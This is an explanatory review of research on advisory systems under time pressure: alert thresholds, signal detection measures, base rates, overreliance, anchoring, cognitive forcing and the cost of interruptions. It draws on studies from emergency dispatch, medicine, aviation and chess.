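# AI advice under time pressure: when a system should speak, state uncertainty, defer or stay silent

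## What an advisory system can do, and how its errors are counted

An advisory system is software that recommends an action or warns of a problem while a person makes the final decision. Such systems warn pilots of nearby aircraft, alert doctors to dangerous prescriptions, and help cargo screeners choose which items to open. Many of these people have only seconds or minutes to act, and reading advice takes some of that time, so a designer must decide when the software should show something as well as what it should show. Most of the research comes from medicine and from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the vocabulary comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists later adopted.

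Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen have worked with an advisory system of this kind. When a caller to 112 describes someone who has collapsed, the dispatcher must work out whether the heart has stopped, so that the caller can start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. Dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a machine-learning model that analysed calls in progress. Every second it recalculated the probability of an arrest from the conversation so far, and when that probability passed a fixed threshold, a conspicuous warning could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers were free to ignore the warning,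 but those who accepted it had instructions to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.

When the model suspected a cardiac arrest on an eligible call, the trial randomly assigned whether the dispatcher saw the warning. Among the calls that turned out to be real arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the warning and 90.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took about 1.7 minutes either way, although the model had passed its threshold about 20 seconds earlier. If they had acted on every warning they saw, they would have recognised 22 more arrests out of 318. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers had not complied with the alerts and should have had more training. They may be right, but only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, a figure that even a good detector can produce.

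### Four options

In any given case, the system can give its advice, as the Copenhagen warning did. It can also give advice and state how uncertain it is. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, built a simulated cockpit display in which a synthesised voice said "conflict conflict" when another aircraft was on course to pass within three miles, and "traffic traffic" when the case was borderline. The system can also defer, which means telling the person that it has no advice on this case and leaving the judgement to them, or it can stay silent. Abstention covers any case where the system withholds its advice because of a rule, whether or not it tells the person, and deferral is the form in which it does tell them.

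Silence is hard to interpret. In the Copenhagen trial, a screen without a warning could mean that the model had checked the call and found nothing, that it had suspected an arrest but the trial had suppressed the alert, or that the servers were down. The dispatcher could not tell which. Outages were frequent enough that the model processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 incoming calls. An explicit message that the system was deferring would have removed some of this doubt, but the dispatcher would have had to read it in the middle of an emergency call.

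Some designers deliberately have a system withhold advice. *When not to help* (2025) presents a planning framework for deciding when an assistant should offer help, and concludes that strategic silence can be as valuable as guidance. The effect on users seems to depend on whether they consider themselves experts. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that selective advice kept self-described experts willing to engage with the system, while the missing advice reduced engagement among people who did not see themselves as experts.

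### Where advice ends and automation begins

A paper on aviation from MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises the four stages into which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided what automation can do: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A machine can do a lot at one stage and nothing at the next. The Copenhagen model took in the call (the first stage) and estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest (the second). Its warning was strictly a diagnosis, but the dispatchers' protocol attached an action to it, so in practice the model also played a part in the third stage. The dispatcher still carried out the fourth stage, sending the ambulance.

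MITRE also describes a scale of five modes. In "decision support", the system suggests, and the human decides and acts. In the next mode up, the system decides and acts once the human concurs, and in the one after that, the human can only veto. Advice, as used here, goes no further than decision support. This boundary is less firm in practice, because a person with ten seconds left and no way to check a suggestion may do little more than concur.

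A wrong alert from an advisory system leads to a wrong action only if the person follows it, whereas automation that acts by itself acts on every false alarm. Even acting on every alert can be tolerable. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed all the model's alerts, including 4,283 false ones, the total number of ambulances sent out would have risen by 2.7%.

### Hits, misses and the threshold between them

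Detectors make mistakes because the evidence is ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In its simplified example, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 must come from a normal eye and a reading of 45 from an eye with glaucoma, but a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The designer therefore picks a threshold, say 30, and the detector alerts at that value or above.

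Every case then ends in one of four ways. An alert on a diseased eye is a hit, and an alert on a healthy eye is a false alarm. Silence on a diseased eye is a miss, and silence on a healthy eye is a correct silence, also called a correct rejection or a true negative. The hit rate is the share of diseased eyes that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy eyes that do. These two rates describe the detector completely, because the miss rate is 1 minus the hit rate and the correct-silence rate is 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

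Sensitivity, or how well the evidence separates problem cases from sound ones, limits how good the rates can be. Better sensors or more data improve it. At a given sensitivity, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Swets and colleagues give the example of breast cancer screening. If the radiologist calls for further tests whenever the estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5%, the hit rate might be 80% and the false-alarm rate 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2% would raise the hit rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 50%. The lower threshold would find 15 more of every 100 women with cancer, but it would also give a needless scare to 30 more of every 100 women without it.

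The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve and the two curves have equal spread, d′ is the distance between their peaks. The stricter screening threshold gives a d′ of about 1.68 and the lenient one about 1.64, so by this measure they are practically the same detector at two settings. Wickens and Colcombe similarly varied the threshold of their two-level cockpit alert. With 46 real conflicts and 34 harmless passes, the neutral setting produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms. The lower threshold produced 4 misses and 16 false alarms, so total errors stayed at 20.

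Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, and "specificity" for the share of sound cases that get no warning. This causes confusion. Blomberg and colleagues report that the model had a sensitivity of 85.0% against the dispatchers' 77.5%, and write that it surpassed human recognition. The model did find more arrests, but its false-alarm rate was 2.6% against 0.4%. Using both rates, the formula gives a d′ of roughly 3.0 for the model and 3.4 for the dispatchers. On the bell-curve assumption, the model was somewhat worse at telling arrests from other calls, and its threshold was more lenient. However, the model was working from less of the conversation, since it typically flagged an arrest before the dispatcher recognised it, and the dispatchers' score includes some calls on which they had seen its warning.

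### When the problem is rare

Hit and false-alarm rates measure how often a detector alerts when there is something to detect and when there isn't. The person at the screen sees an alert or a silence and doesn't yet know whether it is right. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, calls these the developer's view and the operator's view. Two other measures describe the operator's view. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, and the negative predictive value is the share of silences that are right.

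Both depend on the base rate, which is how often the problem occurs among all the cases the system checks. Take a problem that occurs in 1 case in 1,000, and a detector that catches 95% of problems and raises a false alarm in 5% of sound cases. Over 100,000 cases the counts come out like this:

| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Problem present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No problem | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
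| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,090 alerts, 95 are right, which is a positive predictive value of 1.9%. Of the 94,910 silences, all but 5 are right, a negative predictive value of 99.99%. The detector has done nothing unusual. Sound cases outnumber problems by 999 to 1, and 5% of a very large group is many more cases than 95% of a very small one. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for the base rate, the general formula is:

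Positive predictive value = H × p / (H × p + F × (1 − p))

Both percentages are misleading on their own. An alert that is wrong 98 times in 100 is still informative because it raises the chance of a problem from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 54, which might be ample reason to act if the problem is a cardiac arrest. The figure for silence is high mostly because the problem is rare. A device that never sounded an alert would be right 99.9% of the time. Silence from this detector lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000.

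Raising the share of correct alerts is difficult while the base rate stays this low. At the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1% for half the alerts to be correct. The share also depends heavily on the base rate: 16% of the same detector's alerts would be correct if the problem occurred in 1 case in 100, and 68% if it occurred in 1 case in 10.

Cazares uses this in an invented example about air cargo. A first scanner checks 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It flags 590, of which 90 are real threats, so its positive predictive value is 15%. A second, more expensive scanner checks only those 590 and flags 108, of which 88 (81%) are real threats. Its false-alarm rate is 4%, hardly better than the first scanner's 5%, so most of the gain comes from the higher base rate among the items it receives. The example assumes that the second scanner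 clears most of the harmless items the first one flagged.

Car collision warnings have the same difficulty. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that even when a system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate, most of its warnings will be false because collisions are so rare. The rarity of cardiac arrests similarly explains the Copenhagen result. They made up 0.7% of the calls that the model processed, and with a hit rate of 85.0% and a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, the formula gives the trial's observed figure of 17.8% of warnings being correct. When a dispatcher hesitated over a warning, it was wrong more than four times in five.

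When the event a system warns about is rare, most of its alerts can be false. Laboratory experiments can hide this by making the event common. In the Wickens and Colcombe study, more than half of the aircraft were on conflicting courses, so 78% of the two-level alerts were right at the neutral setting. The same detector facing 1 conflict in 1,000 aircraft would be right in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 alerts. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had students search photographs for human figures with an imperfect aid, at a base rate of about 30%. People in experiments like these have much better reason to believe an alert than most people at work do, so their behaviour may not carry over to the workplace.

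### Words for what the person does

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance with a warning system, which is acting on its alerts, from reliance, which is taking no precaution while it is silent. A person complies with a smoke detector by leaving the building when it rings, and relies on it by going to bed without checking the stove because it has not rung. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reduce reliance.

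Schuler and Yang also distinguish blind from verified responses. Leaving the building as soon as the alarm sounds is blind compliance, whereas looking for smoke before leaving is verified compliance. In their experiment, blind compliance was the proportion of alerts on which a participant reported a threat without looking at the photographs, and blind reliance was the proportion of silences on which the participant neither looked nor reported anything. The Copenhagen trial could measure only compliance because it randomised only calls that had triggered an alert, so it could not show whether dispatchers grew less watchful on the silent calls.

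Overreliance is following wrong advice. Because it is a response to advice the system gives, it is not an excess of reliance in Meyer's sense, despite the name. Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue in place of one's own search for evidence. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because no alert appeared.

Many researchers who study AI assistance use "reliance" more loosely, to mean following advice of any kind. For example, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of AI information in complex decisions, refers to "reliance on correct advice" and "over-reliance on incorrect advice". A reported increase in reliance may therefore mean that people accepted more recommendations, or that they checked less while the system showed nothing.

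## How people use advice when time is short

In most experiments on advice under time pressure, the system gives a recommendation on every case, so the experiments can't measure how people rely on its silence. They measure how often people follow advice, especially wrong advice, which is overreliance. Deadlines often make people follow both right and wrong advice more, but some researchers have found the reverse. The difference seems to depend on whether people see the advice before or after forming their own view.

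Psychologists cite anchoring to explain how people use advice when time is short. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, usually by too little. Adjusting takes effort. People tend to stop once they reach a plausible answer, and they stop sooner when they have less time.

### Two experiments with opposite results

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether students had passed or failed a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and had them practise on 15 students. In the test, participants saw the AI's prediction alongside the facts and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. For 8 of the 36 students, the researchers had deliberately reversed a correct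 prediction. Overreliance, meaning agreement with these false predictions, fell from 52% with 10 seconds to 33% with 25 seconds. The trend was statistically significant but imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants worked on spatial puzzles and estimated counts. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion, then gave a final answer. They were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time to make the final decision. The effect of shortening the time before the first answer varied by task.

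Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that anchoring explains both findings. In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to where they had started. Rastogi's participants saw the AI's prediction first, so adjusting meant disagreeing with it, whereas Cao's participants started from their own answer, so adjusting meant accepting the AI's.

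Rastogi and colleagues also write anchoring as a formula. For a yes-or-no decision, it is:

odds of "yes" = (evidence ratio)^α × (advice ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The evidence ratio is how many times more likely the facts of the case are if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no". The advice ratio is the same comparison for the AI's output, and the prior odds are the odds the person gave "yes" beforehand. The person answers "yes" if the product of these three terms, each raised to its exponent, is above 1. When all three exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, which combines the evidence correctly as long as the facts and the advice are independent. A person who anchors on the advice has a β, the exponent on the advice ratio, above 1.

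Suppose someone has no prior leaning and the facts favour "fail" by 6 to 1. The AI is right 80% of the time, so its prediction of "pass" favours "pass" by 4 to 1. The correct combined odds are 6 to 4 for "fail", so the person should overrule the AI. If β is 2, the person treats the advice as 16 to 1 and follows it.

The formula also allows for another explanation. Someone with ten seconds to read ten facts may take in only some of them, and those might favour "fail" by 2 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. Following the advice is then correct even with β at 1. Both explanations predict more agreement with the AI at short deadlines, and the experiment could not distinguish between them.

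Their second experiment, with 479 people, included a group that received no advice. On cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong, this group was right 61.8% of the time with 25 seconds per student, compared with 37.5% for people who had the same time but saw the AI's prediction. Part of this loss was reasonable behaviour, because anyone who gives advice some weight will lose accuracy when it is wrong, and the researchers had again overstated how good the AI was. But the extra time did little to prevent the loss, since people with only 18 seconds were right 36.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when the system also reported that its confidence was low, which suggests that people need a reason to use extra time, not just the time itself.

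### Advice before or after the person's own answer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tried both orders on the same task in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Their participants, also lay people recruited online, played doctors treating a series of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own treatment plan, a set of rules linking combinations of symptoms to medicines. Some rules produced an intermediate symptom, which then counted towards another rule. Each alien had two correct medicines. The one that treated more of the symptoms scored 1 point, and the other scored half a point. All the information was on the screen, so participants needed no medical knowledge.

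The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so someone who always followed it would score 0.70 on average. It also gave an intermediate symptom as its reason. One group saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Another group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without advice, and a fourth never got advice. To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen. One covered the whole shift, and the other counted down 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero. Nothing happened to people who overran the second timer.

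In the first experiment, 159 people worked four shifts of five minutes, with the timers on in alternate shifts. When people saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. However, people who had worked against the timers kept up their faster pace after the timers had gone, so the shifts without timers were a poor comparison. The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute shift, either with timers or without. Overreliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed:

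| | Score, no timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Score, timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No advice | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Random mixture | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without timers, the three groups with advice did not differ significantly on any measure. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per alien than people who answered first, and they followed poor recommendations 15 percentage points more often. Yet the two groups' scores were almost the same. The recommended medicine was not the best one for only 40% of aliens, so the extra overreliance affected about 6 aliens in 100, and on some of those the recommended medicine still earned half a point. People who saw the advice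 first probably also followed more of the good recommendations, which would have raised their scores.

At 41 seconds each, a person can treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with about 22 at 55 seconds each. With the scores in the table, that is roughly 22 points compared with 17. The result could be different on a hospital ward, because a wrong drug there can do far more harm than the loss of one point.

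Anchoring explains why overreliance rose from 41% to 59% when the advice came first. It explains less well why overreliance also rose, from 36% to 44%, among people who answered before seeing the advice. Cao and colleagues' result suggests that a deadline should have made these people keep their own answers. Swaroop and colleagues describe the rise in this group as marginal, and they did not separate the time people spent on their first answer from the time they spent reconsidering it. Perhaps people who had rushed their first answer had little confidence in it and gave it up more easily.

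Some people overrelied on the advice more than others, and those who followed a lot of poor advice in the first half of the shift usually did so in the second. When Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into two equal groups by overreliance, only the group that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice. Short personality questionnaires barely predicted who would be in which group, so a system would have to learn this from how a person responds to its advice.

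### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, which pathologists normally do by eye. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

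The researchers measured how far each expert had moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI|)

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its figure. If an expert first said 20%, the AI said 40%, and the expert's final estimate was 30%, the weight is 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference is statistically significant but small. In the example, it would move the final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%.

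The measure is flawed because any change in an expert's estimate adds to the weight, even a change away from the AI, and experts who see the same image two weeks apart will not give exactly the same figure twice. But a regression that accounts for the direction of the change showed the same pattern. The AI's share of the final estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, and the share of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A weight of about one half is not a mistake in itself, because averaging two independent estimates is often sensible.

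Rosbach and colleagues looked for harm using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one common form of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. Half of these cases occurred with the countdown and half without it. The average error in them was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but the cases were so few and the errors so varied that the difference could be chance. In another 29 assessments, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI's help made estimates more accurate on average, but at the threshold it caused slightly more errors than it corrected.

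More experienced participants gave the AI less weight. The weight fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step experience scale, the same amount that the countdown added.

Following advice more often helps if the advice is good enough. In the drone simulation in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people searching for targets followed an automated aid more often when they had less time, and this improved their results when the aid was highly reliable. Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, which used a luggage-screening task where people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. The person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have alone.

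### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing features make people think before they can take up advice, often by asking for their own answer before showing the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduces overreliance without time pressure. When Swaroop and colleagues tested it under time pressure, participants took about a third longer per case and their overreliance was 15 points lower. Their average score was 0.02 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People who have already committed to an answer may also turn down good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues cite several experiments in which cognitive forcing made people accept fewer recommendations, whether or not these were correct, and users found such systems less useful.

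Judging by those figures, cognitive forcing doesn't seem worth the extra time in an emergency. But Rieger and Manzey's aid reduced the harm done by the deadline only when its advice came after the person's own assessment, even though their participants had far less time than Swaroop's. The delay also varies. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared giving advice before and after people made their own assessment of X-rays, and found no difference in how long they took.

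A likely reason is that advice saves more work on some tasks than on others. In the alien puzzles, checking one recommended medicine against the rules is much quicker than finding the best one, and people who must answer before seeing the advice can't use that shortcut. Someone reading an X-ray has to look at it with or without advice. If so, asking for an answer first has little downside when the person would have formed a judgement anyway, or when the system needs time to gather its own evidence.

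A designer could require people to answer before seeing the advice only for the people and cases that need it. In an exploratory analysis of participants who got the random mixture under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found that people prone to overreliance scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other participants scored about the same with either order and were faster with the advice first. The experiment didn't test a system that adapted in this way, so the gain is a projection.

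Answering before seeing the system's advice doesn't protect a person when both make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to give them a reason to look again. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where an AI's wrong output reinforces a pathologist's wrong opinion.

### Information or a recommendation

A system can also gather the relevant facts and leave the conclusion to the person. Mastrianni and colleagues compared this with an explicit recommendation in an online experiment with 35 clinicians who treat severe injuries, most of them surgeons or emergency physicians. The clinicians listened to accounts of 12 injured children, based on real, mostly borderline cases. For each child they decided, among other things, whether to give a blood transfusion and whether to call for neurosurgery. Each account lasted about a minute and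 a half, and the clinicians had 30 seconds after it ended to finish answering.

In three cases, the clinicians had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the speaker reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment once the speaker finished. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of these recommendations wrong.

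The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). They were 1.26 times as high with information alone, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so there may have been no benefit. The clinicians took about the same time in all three conditions. This is some of the best evidence that advice can help experts under time pressure, but it does not establish that a recommendation is better than information alone, because the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

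It is also unclear how much the recommendations contributed to the improvement. In a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, the clinician had answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. Final answers that clinicians chose during the account were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases with information alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. This gap arises partly because the first group excludes clinicians who later corrected a wrong answer, but chance or differences between the cases may explain some of it. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between decisions with a correct recommendation and those with a wrong one. If the recommendations had been the main cause of the improvement, accuracy should have been higher when they were correct.

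When a recommendation did appear in time, clinicians rarely changed their answers. Those who had answered wrongly and then saw a correct recommendation switched to the right answer 15 times and kept their wrong answer 51 times. Clinicians abandoned a correct answer after a wrong recommendation only twice. Like Cao's lay participants, they mostly stayed with their first answer, which protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using good advice.

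Clinicians gave about half of their first answers before hearing any findings from the physical examination, which makes it difficult to decide when an emergency system should give its recommendation. A recommendation early enough to influence those answers would rest on the same incomplete information and be wrong more often, but one that waited for all the findings would reach many clinicians after they had decided.

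Eighteen of the clinicians said they had taken the recommendations into account, and twelve said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued even a wrong recommendation because it "forces me to stop and think". Others worried that overruling the system could have legal consequences or make colleagues distrust them, a pressure that lay people solving puzzles do not face.

### Pointing to the problem or naming the action

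A system can give even less than a summary of the facts by telling the person only that the current decision is important. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment in which about 300 chess players, 36 of them with master titles, played full games. In some games, a program revealed the best move at certain critical moments, which the researchers call an action signal. In others, it flagged the same moments as critical without suggesting a move, which they call an attention signal. In the rest, the players had no help.

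Players did better with either signal than with none. Action signals improved the move itself more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the following moves, which they played without help. After attention signals, they played the following moves better. Experts got over 70% of the benefit of an action signal from an attention signal, while weaker players gained less from knowing only that the moment was critical.

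The researchers think that players stopped making an effort when the program gave them the answer, and one player admitted to becoming lazy. There is another possible explanation. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that the action a strong model rates best is best only if equally good actions follow it, and a person may not be able to find them. A chess program's move can lead to a position that the program would win but the player does not understand. Players would then do worse on the following moves however hard they tried.

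The two explanations call for different designs. If people stop thinking when they get an answer, the system should withhold the answer and flag the decision. If people cannot follow through on the advice, the system should recommend the action that the particular user can best carry out, even if a stronger player would choose another.

Withholding the answer is harder to justify when time is short. An attention signal interrupts the person, and it improves their decision only if they have time to think. For this reason, the chess researchers recommend action signals when speed matters more than reflection, such as a warning that tells a pilot how to avoid a collision. Their experiment compared kinds of signal but did not vary the time available, so it did not test this recommendation. A pilot who follows such a warning also has to fly the aircraft afterwards, so a manoeuvre that is slightly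 worse in theory may be the better recommendation if the pilot can recover from it easily.

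## Deciding whether advice is worth the interruption

An alert helps a person who is about to make a mistake. Someone who was going to decide correctly anyway gains nothing from it, loses some time, and may change a right answer to a wrong one. Since the system can't reliably distinguish between these people, the designer has to compare an alert's average benefit with its average harm.

### A rule for a single alert

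Call the chance that the person is about to err p. If they are, the alert corrects them with probability r, and the correction avoids a loss L, so the average gain is p × r × L. The person pays the interruption cost, c, whether or not they needed the alert. There is also a chance of 1 − p that the person was right, in which case the alert misleads them with probability m and causes a harm H. The system should speak when the gain exceeds the costs:

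p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × m × H

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of error at which an alert is worthwhile:

p > (c + m × H) / (r × L + m × H)

In an example with invented numbers, a system checks prescriptions for wrong doses. Its alerts lead doctors to correct 60% of the wrong doses it flags, and each correction avoids 100 units of harm. Each interruption does 2 units of harm. The alerts also mislead 5% of the doctors who were right, and each of these mistakes does 40 units of harm. The system should therefore speak when p, the probability that the dose is wrong, exceeds 4/62, or about 0.065.

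Now suppose the ward gets busy. Doctors read alerts hastily, so r falls to 0.3, and c, the loss from each interruption, rises to 5 units. The threshold for giving a warning rises to 7/32, or about 0.22. In calm conditions, a warning at p = 0.1 is worth giving because its expected gain is 6 units and its expected loss is 3.8. In a rush, the gain falls to 3 and the loss rises to 6.8, so the warning is no longer worth giving. Either change alone would have reversed the decision, because the lower r raises the threshold to 0.125 and the higher c raises it to 0.113.

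Here p is the chance that an alert helps, which can be much lower than the chance that a problem exists. In the Copenhagen trial, 17.8% of the alerts were correct, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests without a warning, so the chance that an alert concerned an arrest they would miss was only about 1.7%. Even if the alerts caused the whole gain of 2.6 percentage points in recognition, only about 1 alert in 216 led to an extra recognition. The alerts were worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 216 times as bad as the average harm from showing one alert, which is quite possible when a life is at stake.

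### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* is the classic use of this reasoning in interface design. It sets out twelve principles for software in which either the person or the machine can take the next step. Several of them concern the decision to speak. The software should weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting, consider what the user is focused on, and ask a question when the answer would settle an important doubt. It should also make wrong guesses easy to dismiss and offer something less specific when it is unsure.

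Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email software. LookOut used a classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the chance that the reader of a message wanted to schedule an appointment. Depending on that chance, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. If it couldn't work out the exact day, it showed the whole week.

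To decide between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: the system acts or doesn't, and the user wants the help or doesn't. The two options are equally good at this probability:

p* = cost of unwanted action / (cost of unwanted action + benefit of wanted action)

The bar is the same as before. An unneeded alert loses c + m × H, and a needed one gains an average of r × L − c. Together these add up to r × L + m × H.

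Asking usually has a value between those of acting and staying silent. It wastes less than an unwanted action, but it helps less than doing what the user wants. This creates two thresholds. The system should stay silent below the lower one, ask between them and act above the upper one. A light alert can be the middle option instead of a question. In the invented example, the system might just highlight the dose, which carries a penalty of 1 unit, corrects 30% of errors and misleads 1% of the doctors who were right. Silence is then best below p = 0.046, the highlight up to 0.082, and the full alert above that.

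In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of language-model assistants that offer help unasked, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to any number of options. If the value of each option changes in a straight line with p, the best choice can change only where two of the lines cross, and some options may never be best. If using the highlight in the example subtracted 2 units instead of 1, the system should never use it, whatever the value of p. Tang and colleagues also point out that a fixed threshold on p is generally reliable only if the other quantities stay fixed.

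Haste changes several of these quantities at once. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is more disruptive when a user is deep in another task, so the threshold for acting should rise. But when a user is rushed, failing to help may do more harm, which lowers the threshold. In the busy ward, the warning at p = 0.1 would be worthwhile again if an uncorrected error did about 230 units of harm instead of 100. Haste may also raise p, since people in a hurry make more mistakes. A designer who silences the system during busy periods is assuming that the distraction outweighs both effects.

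The stakes in LookOut were low, because a wrong guess usually meant little more than the user having to close a window. Horvitz describes its design and some data on timing, but reports no trial of whether people worked better with it. The case for the thresholds rests on decision theory, and applying them to a clinic or cockpit depends on measuring the harm a wrong guess does there.

### What an interruption costs

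One measure of c is the resumption lag, the time between finishing with an interruption and taking the next useful step in the original task. Another is the number of errors after the interruption, which can rise even when people lose hardly any time.

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat seven steps in a fixed order. The letters of the word UNRAVEL reminded them of the order, and each step was a small choice, such as whether a character was red or yellow. About every six steps, a box covered the task, and the students had to type a few characters before continuing where they had left off.

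Right after interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds, the students went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% later in the sequence. After interruptions of only 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. The first step after the longer interruptions took only 0.3 seconds more than usual, and the shorter ones caused no measurable delay. The students made the choice within each step as accurately as before, so they could still concentrate even though they had lost their place in the sequence.

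The longer interruptions caused four extra errors per 100. If losing one's place did 50 units of harm in the invented example, those errors alone would add 2 units to c, as much as the example assumed for all the harm from an interruption. A designer who looked only at the delay would have put c close to zero.

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew that was preparing to leave Detroit. An air traffic controller interrupted their preflight checklist with new taxi instructions and a warning about possible windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew never resumed the checklist, took off without setting the flaps properly, and crashed. The controller's information was relevant to the flight, but giving it then interrupted a more important task.

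Altmann and colleagues cite experiments in which interruptions reduced errors, for example by restoring attention that had faded during a long task. For someone who has been watching a quiet screen for an hour, c could even be negative.

How disruptive an interruption is also depends on its exact moment. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) interrupted 12 people while they planned routes, edited documents and sorted email. They had previously used pupil size, which increases with mental effort, to find the breaks in each task where effort was lowest and highest. In document editing, the best moment to interrupt was between making the last change and saving, and the worst was between placing the cursor and starting to type.

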